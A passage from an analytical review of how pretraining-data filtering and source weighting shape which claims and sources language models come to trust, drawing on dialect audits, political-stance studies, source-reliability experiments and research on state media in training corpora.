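When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages the blocklist removed into clusters by topic, only 31% were in clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The blocklist removed about 8% of pages but 21% of tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to include a banned word.

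For disputed facts, the loss of medical text matters more than the removal of pornography. An agency's guidance on contraception or sexually transmitted infections could easily contain a banned word, and so could a detailed criticism of it. The study doesn't show which side loses more text. Critics would tend to lose more if they need more words to make their case than the agency needs to state its position.

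The dialect figures need some caution, because the model that assigned the labels was trained on tweets. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check texts from C4 that the same model had labelled as African American English. The speakers found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts labelled with 50 to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. Some of the 42% may therefore be junk pages.

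Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters on matched samples of web pages. Thirteen gave pages labelled as African American English lower average scores than pages labelled as White-aligned English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their reference texts, so using formal reference texts doesn't reliably make a filter score this dialect lower.

The most extreme result was for FineWeb-Edu, where only 0.0009% of pages had the label. This is roughly a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb, the dataset it is drawn from, where about 0.03% had it. The figure for DCLM's filtered dataset was 0.01%, which fits the description in *SmolLM2* (2025) of DCLM as more diverse and conversational than FineWeb-Edu. Evidently, an audit of one current classifier can't replace an audit of another.

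### Political viewpoint

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked at what documents argue for, rather than the writer's dialect or occupation. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six open training datasets and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label included everything with no political content.

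| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later, more selective stage of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
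| Olmo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The labelling models missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. To check this without relying on their labels for individual documents, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 news outlets in the three datasets that record web addresses. Of those outlets, 74 (79%) were left-leaning, and they supplied 80 to 86% of the documents. Because the list itself was mostly left-leaning, this result isn't strong confirmation.

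Stricter filtering doesn't appear to cause the skew. Ceron and colleagues describe The Pile and RefinedWeb as the least curated of the four pretraining datasets, and those two have the highest ratios. The comparison is loose because the datasets also differ in their sources and dates, and none is an unfiltered crawl. A proper audit would label the same pages before and after a filter.

The researchers also measured how the documents in each dataset lean on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue they computed

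stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

where the terms are numbers of documents. A stance of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. Across the eight issues, the stances in any two of the pretraining datasets were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's broad political orientation, although the less curated datasets did differ significantly from the others in how strongly they leaned on foreign policy and on free-market economics.

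This is some evidence against large shifts in viewpoint, but much weaker evidence that minority views survive filtering. Suppose 90 documents support a policy and 10 oppose it, which gives a stance of 0.80. If a filter removed half of the opposing documents and nothing else, the stance would only rise to 0.89. Correlation is even less sensitive, because two datasets correlate perfectly if one leans exactly half as strongly as the other on every issue.

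Finally, Ceron and colleagues compared the datasets with the models trained on them. They asked each model to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in 72 wordings, and sampled 30 answers to each wording. The correlation between the models' stances and those in their training data averaged 0.88. It ranged from 0.66, for a model trained on The Pile that often failed to give a valid answer, to 0.96, for Olmo 3 after training on example answers. Before any post-training, Olmo 3's stances already correlated with those in its two pretraining datasets at 0.91 and 0.92.

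The correlation can't establish the belief link, in which models absorb whatever positions their corpus contains, though that link may well exist. The pretraining datasets are so alike that a model's stances would probably correlate almost as well with a dataset it had never seen. Each correlation also rests on just eight issues, and the researchers themselves say they have found only an association.

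Left and right also don't correspond well to official and dissenting views. A government's position can be on either side and can change after an election. Text from state-controlled media would be a closer match, since it carries the government's own position. Many of the statements are about what a government should do, such as whether childcare should be free, and evidence alone can't show that an institution's answer to such a question is wrong.

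### An audit of dissenting claims

The amount of a dialect that a filter removes doesn't show how many dissenting claims it removes. A filter could remove nearly all African American English and keep every paper in which a scientist disputes an agency's safety limit. It could also treat all dialects equally and still drop the forum posts where a problem was first reported. None of these audits by itself measures deference, or even the loss of dissenting claims, which is the effect on the corpus that matters most for deference.

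The audit that would get closest compares the share kept of correct dissent with the share kept of the official claim. It needs disputes in which the institution turned out to be wrong, and pages written before it changed its position, because after that the official pages carry the correction. The auditor would label each passage as stating the official claim, disputing it for reasons that later held up, or doing neither, and then run the filter. The balance in the corpus changes as follows:

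official-to-dissent ratio after = ratio before × (share of official claims kept / share of correct dissent kept)

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 passages that state the official claim and 100 that correctly dispute it. If a filter keeps 40% of the passages that state the claim and 20% of those that dispute it, 400 and 20 remain, and the ratio doubles from 10:1 to 20:1. When the developer also repeats some sources, the auditor should replace the share kept with the average number of times training uses a passage of each kind.

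The audit also needs disputes in which the institution was right and its critics were wrong. Suppose two filters both keep 40% of official claims and 20% of correct dissent, but one keeps 5% of false dissent and the other keeps 20%. The first does something useful because it keeps correct dissent four times as often as false dissent, while the second keeps both at the same rate. The second pattern seems more likely for filters like the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, which couldn't separate reliable news from unreliable news.

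Much of the method already exists. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measures the share of mentions of named entities, such as people and places, that different filters remove. Filters that compare documents with a high-quality reference corpus removed between 11% and 45% of these mentions. Counting claims is harder than counting names, because a page that mentions an agency might be quoting, defending or attacking it. But the language models that Ceron and colleagues used to label stances on policy could probably do most of this classification, with people checking a sample.

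The main practical difficulty is that correct dissent is often rare. If a filter keeps 20% of dissenting passages, the share measured in a sample of only 100 would often fall anywhere from 12% to 28% by chance alone, and the range is wider if many of the passages come from the same few websites. An auditor would therefore have to pool many disputes. Pooling would hide differences between, say, a dispute in medical journals and one that began with patients sharing their experiences, so it would be worth reporting results separately for formal and informal dissent.

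Even a large gap wouldn't show that a model trained on the filtered text defers too much to institutions. The model might learn the dissenting claim from only twenty good passages, and a model that had learned only the official claim might still change its answer when a user supplies the evidence.

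## How weighting could change what a model believes and whom it trusts

Suppose an audit finds that weighting makes a wrong official claim more common in a corpus. The error could reach the model's answers in two ways. The model could learn the claim because it appears often, as it learns the date of the Declaration of Independence. Or it could learn from the rest of the corpus that the agency that made the claim is reliable, and extend that trust to claims that appear rarely or never in its training data. We say a model trusts a source to the extent that a claim from that source changes its answers more than the same claim from another source would.

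### Absorbing a claim because it is frequent

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to make its weighted prediction loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ wᵢ × log p(documentᵢ)

Here p(documentᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to document i, and wᵢ is the number of times training goes through that document. A document that a filter removes has weight zero.

Now take a question to which every document gives one of two answers. Let W be the total weight of the documents with the wrong answer, R the total weight of those with the right one, and q the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. The part of the loss that depends on q is

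−W log q − R log(1 − q)

which is smallest when

q = W / (W + R)

So a model that fits its training text perfectly gives the wrong answer a probability equal to its weighted share. Suppose a crawl contains 100 documents on a claim, of which 60 are official and wrong and 40 come from other sources and are right:

| What the developer does | Weight of wrong documents | Weight of right documents | Wrong answer's share |
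|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every document once | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Triples the official documents | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Also filters out half of the dissent | 180 | 20 | 90% |

Tripling is much less than the extra weight OpenAI gave Wikipedia in GPT-3. If the 60 official documents are right and the other 40 wrong, the same arithmetic raises the right answer from 60% to 82% or 90%. Since institutions are usually right, weighting presumably improves more answers than it worsens.

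Weighting does more lasting damage by weakening the effect of corrections. Suppose the agency publishes 60 corrected documents while the original 100 stay online, of which 60 are official and wrong and 40 are independent and right. Without weighting, 100 of the 160 documents are now right, or 62.5%. With the official documents tripled, the right answer has a weight of 40 + 180 = 220 out of 400, or 55%. The agency's old and corrected documents cancel out because both get triple weight, so the right answer's lead comes entirely from the 40 independent documents, whose share of the total weight falls from a quarter to a tenth.

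Weighting also increases the number of corrected documents needed before the right answer takes the lead. The number is 21 without weighting, 47 when authoritative sources get triple weight, and 54 if the developer has also filtered out half of the dissent.

Treating the probability of an answer as a weighted share is a simplification, partly because a chatbot might always give its most probable answer. Such a chatbot would be wrong whether the wrong answer's probability was 60% or 90%, so weighting would change its answer only by raising the wrong answer's share above half. For example, if 40 official documents gave the wrong answer and 60 other documents gave the right one, tripling the weight of the official documents would raise the wrong answer's share from 40% to 67%.

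Models also learn less from repeated copies of a document than from paraphrases of it. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on short descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one that replies in German, and then tested whether it could answer as those chatbots would. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With 300 different paraphrases of each, it reached 17%.

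*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a related weakness in two newer models. After training on repeated statements of a fact, the models often gave roughly correct answers that failed strict marking, and they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking. So training a model three times on an agency's page probably teaches it the agency's claim less well than training it on three newspaper articles that each describe the claim in their own words.

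The formula also assumes that the model learns a single answer to each question. But the model could learn one answer for text that looks like a health leaflet and another for text that looks like a patients' forum. The wording of a user's question could then determine which answer the model gives.

A model doesn't seem to need credible text to absorb a claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a Llama model that rated many invented training documents as highly synthetic but still updated its beliefs when researchers trained it on them.

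### Why consistent errors are hard to detect

The formula above does not favour an answer for being correct. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether actual training does. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another a single false rule for each type of problem produced all the errors of that type.

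The main measure was the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% with random errors and 49% with consistent ones. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution with random errors. In further runs with models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, scores were 54 to 57% with random errors and 49 to 51% with consistent ones.

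The models slightly favoured correct solutions over scattered errors, but did not favour them over errors that followed a consistent false rule. When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions three to two, the models ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. At four to one, they did so in 90%.

A second disadvantage of scattered errors is that no single wrong answer appears often. If half of the documents are right and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer has a 50% share and each wrong one has 5%. Even a model that only copies frequencies, with no preference for truth, would then give the right answer ten times as often as any single wrong one.

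This effect misled Krestnikov at first. In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models prefer truth because true systems are simpler to compress, relying on comparisons between the correct answer and one wrong answer at a time. Adding a second false rule raised the correct answer's win rate in those comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability turned out to have stayed at 48%. Krestnikov withdrew the argument in the revised paper.

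Institutional errors are usually consistent. An agency that sets a safe dose too high will print the same figure on all its pages, and newspapers will copy it. The agency's critics may disagree about the true figure. If 60 documents give the agency's dose and four groups of ten each give a different lower one, the official figure appears in six times as many documents as any rival, but only one and a half times as many as all the rivals combined. The critics would agree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the official dose is safe.

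Models might still be able to detect some consistent errors. One false rule of a different kind, which corrupted only the first step of each solution, did less well than the correct solution, which kept a share of 56%. A false claim about a drug also has consequences that a large corpus might contradict, for example in hospital statistics, whereas the models in these experiments had mostly seen isolated maths problems.

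But errors that vary from case to case can still compete better with the correct answer if the variation is predictable. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct solution's share was about 43% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared, compared with 55% when the choice was random. Krestnikov cautions that the difference could come from lower confidence in the correct solution or from a shift towards the false system.

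### Learning that a source is reliable

The best-controlled evidence that models can learn to trust a source comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions that linked an alias to a person, and on questions and answers that described the person using only the alias.

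Each definition carried one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, so if one defined an alias as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen, while definitions with the second tag never matched. Because the tags were meaningless, the model could learn which one was reliable only by comparing the definitions with the answers.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions, and then asked it about the people those aliases referred to. Its answers matched the definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Across models of different sizes, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

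A variation with imperfect tags more closely resembles an agency that is occasionally wrong. When each tag was right about half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that fitted the answers. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people, the model absorbed the wrong definitions with that tag more than the right definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers supported the right ones.

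This looks like a small-scale case of over-deference, but the model was tested on whom an alias stood for, and only the definitions gave that answer directly. The contrary evidence came as facts such as an occupation or a place of birth, so the model would have had to infer the conflict.

The model may also have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favor the reliable one. In one test, it absorbed definitions with a new third tag better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they combined both stages into one, the model absorbed definitions with the reliable tag better than those with the new one.

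Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer a partial explanation of how the trust arises. For each piece of text, training calculates a small adjustment to the model's internal numbers. The researchers found that the adjustment for a new definition was closer in direction to the adjustments for questions about the same alias when the definition had the reliable tag. Learning such a definition would therefore also improve the model's answers to those questions.

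The researchers also tried to use the model's internal activity while it answered to identify which tag had introduced an alias. They couldn't do so with their standard word order, which suggests that the tag affected how much the model learned and that the model didn't retrieve the tag when answering. If real sources work the same way, a model couldn't easily discount an agency's old claims after the agency lost its credibility.

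*Taken out of context* has a similar experiment with more natural sources. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, GPT-3's training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the remaining 20:

| How often TechNews was right | How often GPT-3 gave TechNews's description of new chatbots |
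|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model thus agreed nine times out of ten with a source that was right three times out of four. As in the food-safety example, always following the more reliable source isn't over-deference in itself. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both this result and the one with tags as a kind of inference, in which the source's reliability is the hypothesis that explains the training data.

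In these experiments, models trusted a source more when it agreed with the rest of the training text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found the same pattern and showed that writing style also affected which statements a model favored. They invented 1,000 people, wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them in different styles, and fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on both. Given one statement from each set, the model rated the newspaper version as likelier than the social media version in 61% of cases, and likelier than the novel-style version in 64%. It favored scientific reports about as much as newspapers. Larger models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly.

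The researchers suspected that models favour formal text because it tends to agree with most other text. To test this, they added plain biographies that mostly supported one of two invented newspapers. The model then favoured that newspaper's version for people it had no other evidence about. Its preference for newspaper style over novels disappeared when the added biographies supported both equally, and reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten.

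The two routes are connected because how often a claim appears helps determine which sources look reliable. If a developer repeats news reports in the training data that copy an agency's position, the agency appears to have more independent support than it does.

### Domain names and stored knowledge

A label can also affect how much a model remembers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. One-eighth of the training text was useful, meaning that each of its facts appeared 100 times. The rest was junk drawn from the biographies of 100 million other people, so its facts appeared less than once on average.

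The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful text alone. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, the amount fell only by half. When each fact appeared 300 times, the junk cut storage by a factor of three without the marker and did not reduce it with the marker.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and recommend adding domain names to training data to reduce the harm from junk data. They conclude that models can detect on their own which domains are rich in high-quality knowledge.

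"High-quality" overstates what the marker identified, though. It can only have identified text whose facts appear often, because all the biographies were equally fictitious and the junk didn't contradict the useful text. An agency that states its position on hundreds of pages also produces text of this kind, whether or not it is right. A side effect that one patient mentions once on a forum is more like the junk, so a model might store it poorly even if no filter removes it.

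### The truthful persona

A model could also learn to trust a whole class of writers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful writers resemble each other, such as in their formal style and the facts they agree on. A model could learn to recognise this group, which they call a truthful persona, and expect its members to be right on other topics too.

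They tested the idea with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether blood type influences personality. Training the chatbot Alpaca on some of the correct answers raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

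Those figures come from an automatic judge. Human graders put the rise at 32% to 58%, and on a second set of misconceptions the rise was small enough to be chance. Some of the improvement may also come from the model answering "no" more often, which is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA.

The researchers count text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field believe. The experts are right about blood types and personality, so the experiment can't show whether Alpaca learned to give true answers or to give the experts' answers. Testing that would require questions on which the experts are wrong.

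A second experiment shows how a persona could lead a model to trust a source too much. Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations by simulated authors, who used each symbol with either its true or its false meaning. In one version, some authors were right about nearly every symbol and others about almost none. The model then predicted that an author who was right about three symbols would be right about a fourth, which that author had never used in the training data. In another version, each author was right about different symbols. There the model predicted that the most truthful author would be wrong about the fourth symbol, apparently because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about it.

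If an agency is right about nearly everything, the first kind of inference would usually give the right answer but fail on the agency's rare errors. Even then, the model might still represent the dissenting answer internally. Simple tests on the model's internal activity could usually recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever author the model was imitating. If the same holds for disputed facts, a different prompt could elicit the dissenting answer.

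More recent work suggests that models don't need formal style to tell true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a model that has recognised one false statement can better predict the next. When they trained small models on such data, an internal signal separating true from false statements developed some time after the models had memorised the facts.

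They also found signs of this in Llama 3 8B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text. The probability it gave to a correct fact was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

In the small models, "true" meant the answer that appeared most often for a given subject. If weighting makes an official error the most frequent answer, a page that correctly disputes it would appear to contain a falsehood. Such a model might then treat the rest of that page as less reliable too.

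### What each route predicts

The two routes can operate together, but a tester can tell them apart by varying the frequency of a claim and its source separately.

| Change | If frequency is responsible | If trust in the source is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The agency makes a claim that is absent from the training text | No advantage for the claim | The model is more likely to accept it |
| Training includes more pages with one of the agency's claims | Belief in that claim rises | Other claims by the agency gain only if its record looks better |
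| Training includes evidence that the agency was wrong on other topics | Belief in the claim stays the same | Belief in all the agency's claims falls |
| The developer deletes the agency's name from its pages | Little changes | The effect shrinks, unless the model recognises the style |

An experiment that continues a model's pretraining on state media can show that the model learns repeated claims without showing that it would believe new claims from the same outlets.

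Repeating an agency's pages clearly makes a model more likely to absorb the agency's claims, but it needn't make the model trust the agency more. Suppose other pages in the corpus confirm 90 of the agency's claims and contradict 10. Tripling the number of agency pages leaves the share confirmed at 90%. If a filter instead removes the pages that contradict five of the 10 disputed claims, the share rises to 90 out of 95, or about 95%. Filtering out dissent could therefore make a model both more likely to absorb the disputed claims and more trusting of the agency in general.

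It is uncertain how much of this trust shows up when people use finished models. The experiments with tags and invented outlets used small, artificial datasets in which the source was easy to identify. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much existing models changed their answers after a user told them what a source had said. The size of the change barely correlated with the source's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07).

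When the researchers had the models rate each source first, the changes correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but only about 0.09 with an independent measure of reliability. So the models used their opinions of sources, at least when prompted to form them, but those opinions were poor. This weakens the case that models will learn warranted trust from the corpus without help.

The effect of a correction also depends on the route. If frequency is responsible, new pages gradually outweigh old ones, as in the example with 60 corrected documents. Trust in the agency isn't enough to determine which claim the model believes, because the old claim and the correction come from the same source. The model would also have to learn that later statements replace earlier ones. Li and colleagues found that a model can learn something similar. They attributed all the conflicting biographies to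 one invented newspaper and made its issues numbered below 1,000 more consistent with other text than the later issues. The model came to favour the lower-numbered issues. A model could learn the opposite preference, for newer statements, from a real corpus, but only if the pages carry dates and enough of the superseded ones are recognisably out of date.

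## Evidence from state media in training data

The experiments with invented aliases and outlets do not show whether real official text, in the amounts that institutions publish, changes what a model says about those institutions. State media are the closest available test. Governments that control the press publish a lot of text with a consistent message, usually free online, so an effect of official text should be easiest to see in their case.

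*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies, five about China and one comparing 37 other countries. Only one of the six, a training experiment, shows that official text causes a model's answers to change. The others show that such text is in training data, and that finished models answer as one would expect if it had influenced them.

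### Official text in open and commercial corpora

The researchers searched nearly 190 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long runs of words that also appeared in articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. For comparison, they used 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

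They found 3.1 million such pages, which is 1.64% of the corpus and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% among pages that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, but close to the overall figure among pages about football or the weather. A source's share of the whole corpus can therefore be a poor guide to its share of the text on a disputed question.

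Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. Most of the others probably contain standard official wording that had spread across the Chinese web. A developer who blocked every state outlet by its web address would therefore miss most of this text. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, because most of the matching pages share only some passages with the official articles.

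Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what commercial models had memorised. They picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state text and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

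The researchers checked whether official slogans are easy to guess. In a sample of CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary phrases had only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. This is good evidence that the companies trained on state text, but it isn't evidence of the models' opinions, since a model can recite a slogan without endorsing it.

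### Training a model on scripted news

For the causal test, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without the pages that resembled state text

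Each version then had the same post-training, mostly in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. If training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new model's answer about 50% of the time.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on unscripted news or web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

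Since only the added text differed, it must have caused the differences between versions. But part of the 80% comes from training on any Chinese text, because ordinary web pages also had some effect. It is less certain that the scripting itself explains the gap between the two kinds of news, because the articles were matched using broad topic categories, such as business and finance, and the scripted ones may have covered more flattering events. The 80% measures how often the new model's answer was more favourable, not by how much. A slightly warmer tone in most answers could produce the same figure, although the answers about autocracy show that some changes were large.

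The result held in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was weaker when the questions were in English. It also shrank when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in the language of the question can undo some of what a model learns in pretraining.

The experiment used very little text, at most about 3.3 million tokens (6,400 examples of up to 512 tokens each). But the model was trained on this text near the end of its training, without other material mixed in, and its earlier training had included little Chinese text. One of the journal's referees objected that a commercial corpus mixes state text with neutral and critical material, and the authors agreed that the experiment was "only suggestive" about commercial models.

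### What finished models say

A model's answers tend to draw more on text in the language of the question, so if state media text has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. On questions about China, the assistants found the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

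With a language model as the judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in between. A further audit used real people's questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from conversations with ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese.

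These audits show that the language of the question affects the answer, but they can't show that state media are the reason. Chinese text written without state involvement may also be more favourable to China than English text is. Or the model may give favourable answers because someone writing in Chinese is likely to prefer them, which would be user sycophancy. The researchers can rule out a general tendency to be more positive in Chinese, because answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

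The sixth study looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, each with at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and some other results leaned slightly against the government. When the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared.

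This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways, and the groups with the most and the least press freedom have only six countries each. It also can't separate the effect of publishing official text from the effect of censoring everyone else. A model might favour a government only because writing by the government's critics never reached the web.

All the models in these audits date from 2024 or earlier. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, later repeated several of the tests on newer ones. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable local-language answers was −0.89. Every newer model still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Newer models also completed many more of the state phrases, but larger models memorise more of everything, so this alone doesn't show that state influence is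 growing.

Messing also ranked nine newer models by how favourable they were to China. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both languages. Chinese and American developers presumably train on much of the same public web text, so a gap between their models that persists in English is probably due in large part to other choices by the developer, such as post-training.

### Who supplies the official text

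The amount of state media in a crawl depends partly on which other publishers allow crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb datasets. It counts public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media and labels each outlet as editorially independent or controlled. In English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

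That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives a different picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets gained little, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers opting out of web crawling. (They apply 2025 labels to every year, and one large US government broadcaster lost its independent label in 2025. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.)

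Source weighting could make this worse. If a developer tripled the weight of every publicly funded news site in a 2025 crawl, nearly all the extra text would come from controlled outlets. A filter that favors formal prose might have a similar effect, because state news agencies also write formally. These figures exclude private newspapers, so the balance across all news could be quite different.

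State media supply the largest shares of pages in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and more than half of each share comes from controlled outlets. In Scottish Gaelic they supply 6.4%, all from independent outlets.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment on retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. They asked four older models which country various disputed territories belong to, and supplied articles from the state media of the countries involved. A country's articles moved the answers towards its own claims, and English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Supplying articles from all the claimants' state media together made the answers more consistent across languages.

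Retrieving state media articles lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, compared with no retrieval. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, so the test can't identify cases where Wikipedia is wrong. It also doesn't show what the models would have learned from the same articles in training.

Some developers remove official text from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. Tilde first blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda, many of which are illegal in the EU. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, as the Chinese results would suggest. Tilde then sorted this text into 200 topics and dropped those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed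 about 5% of the Russian documents.

This filtering is imprecise, because it removes text by Russian critics of the war along with text by the Kremlin's defenders. It also replaces one authority with another, since the blocklists rely partly on regulators such as Latvia's media council. Trusting those regulators may well be warranted, but the model now depends more on what people write in other languages about the removed topics.

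### From state media to reputable sources

These results may apply to open societies because a model can absorb a repeated claim whether a propaganda department or a food-safety agency wrote it. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have most influence when it produces a large share of the text on a subject, words its main points consistently, and publishes in a language that is spoken mainly in one country and has little other text. Health agencies often meet the first two conditions on technical questions, because clinics and newspapers repeat their advice. If state media can influence models without deliberate help from developers, sources that developers favour might influence them more.

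The researchers tested this on childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries. They asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should have a particular dose. All three models most often gave the age in the US schedule. Where a country's schedule differed from the US one, GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and 17% if it had 98%.

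Public-health text does seem to affect models, but text from a small country's agency usually has less influence than text from a larger agency that dominates the web. This evidence is also correlational. A schedule that differs from the American one isn't an institutional error, and the questions didn't name a country, so the models weren't rejecting evidence when they gave the US answer.

Reputable sources would probably have a weaker effect, because newspapers and journals in open societies publish criticism of official bodies, whereas Chinese state media repeat one message while censors remove the replies. The training experiment also added text that was new to the model, and repeating text it already knows would probably do less.

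The results from countries with a free press seem to support this. Sweden's publicly funded outlets, all of them independent, supply 1.65 million pages in languages other than English, and Sweden is in the group where local-language answers showed no general tilt towards the government. But those answers were compared with answers in English, which is also full of text from reputable institutions. If models defer too much to health agencies in every language, this method would miss it.

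The main weakness of this evidence is that a model can favor an institution without believing it when it is wrong. Most of the questions were about opinions of governments and leaders, and many have no agreed answer. A few were about whether institutions such as courts are trustworthy, which is more relevant, but a model could call an agency trustworthy and still abandon one of the agency's claims when shown a good study that contradicts it.

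The training experiment supports the belief link, at least where official text is consistent and has little competition. In open societies, those conditions are more likely to hold for a narrow technical claim, such as a safe dose that every leaflet repeats, than for claims about the merits of a government. If favouring reputable sources does teach models an institution's errors, it would probably do so first with these technical claims.

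## Testing which source a model believes when sources disagree

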